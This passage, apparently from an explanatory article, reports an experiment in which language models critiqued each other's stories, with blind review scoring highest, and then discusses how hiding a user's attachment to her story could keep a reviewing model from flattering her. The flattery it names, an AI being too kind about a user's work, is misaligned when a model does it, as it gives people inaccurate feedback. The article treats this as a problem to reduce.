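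The researchers compared this method with four others on 100 story prompts. GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including character and world-building. The table shows the average of the five scores for stories written by a small Llama model.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One model writes alone | 3.54 |
| A teacher model advises three students | 3.64 |
| Models debate their drafts | 3.74 |
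| Models discuss their drafts | 3.84 |
| Blind review | 4.00 |

Criticism from other models seems to have improved the stories, judging by GPT-4o's ratings. Nine students also rated stories, but only those from blind review, so their ratings can't confirm that blind review beat the other methods. Part of the advantage over a model writing alone may come from the three rounds of work rather than from the criticism.

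None of these authors had feelings to hurt or a claim of ownership to make, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model will be frank with a person. Its main idea, controlling what each reviewer knows, could still be useful. An assistant could pass a user's story to a second model without her remarks that she wrote it, loves it and spent four years on it. Those remarks then couldn't make the second model kinder, though it might still be too kind to everyone. It would also need some of what the user had said, such as who the story is for and whether she is sending it off tomorrow.
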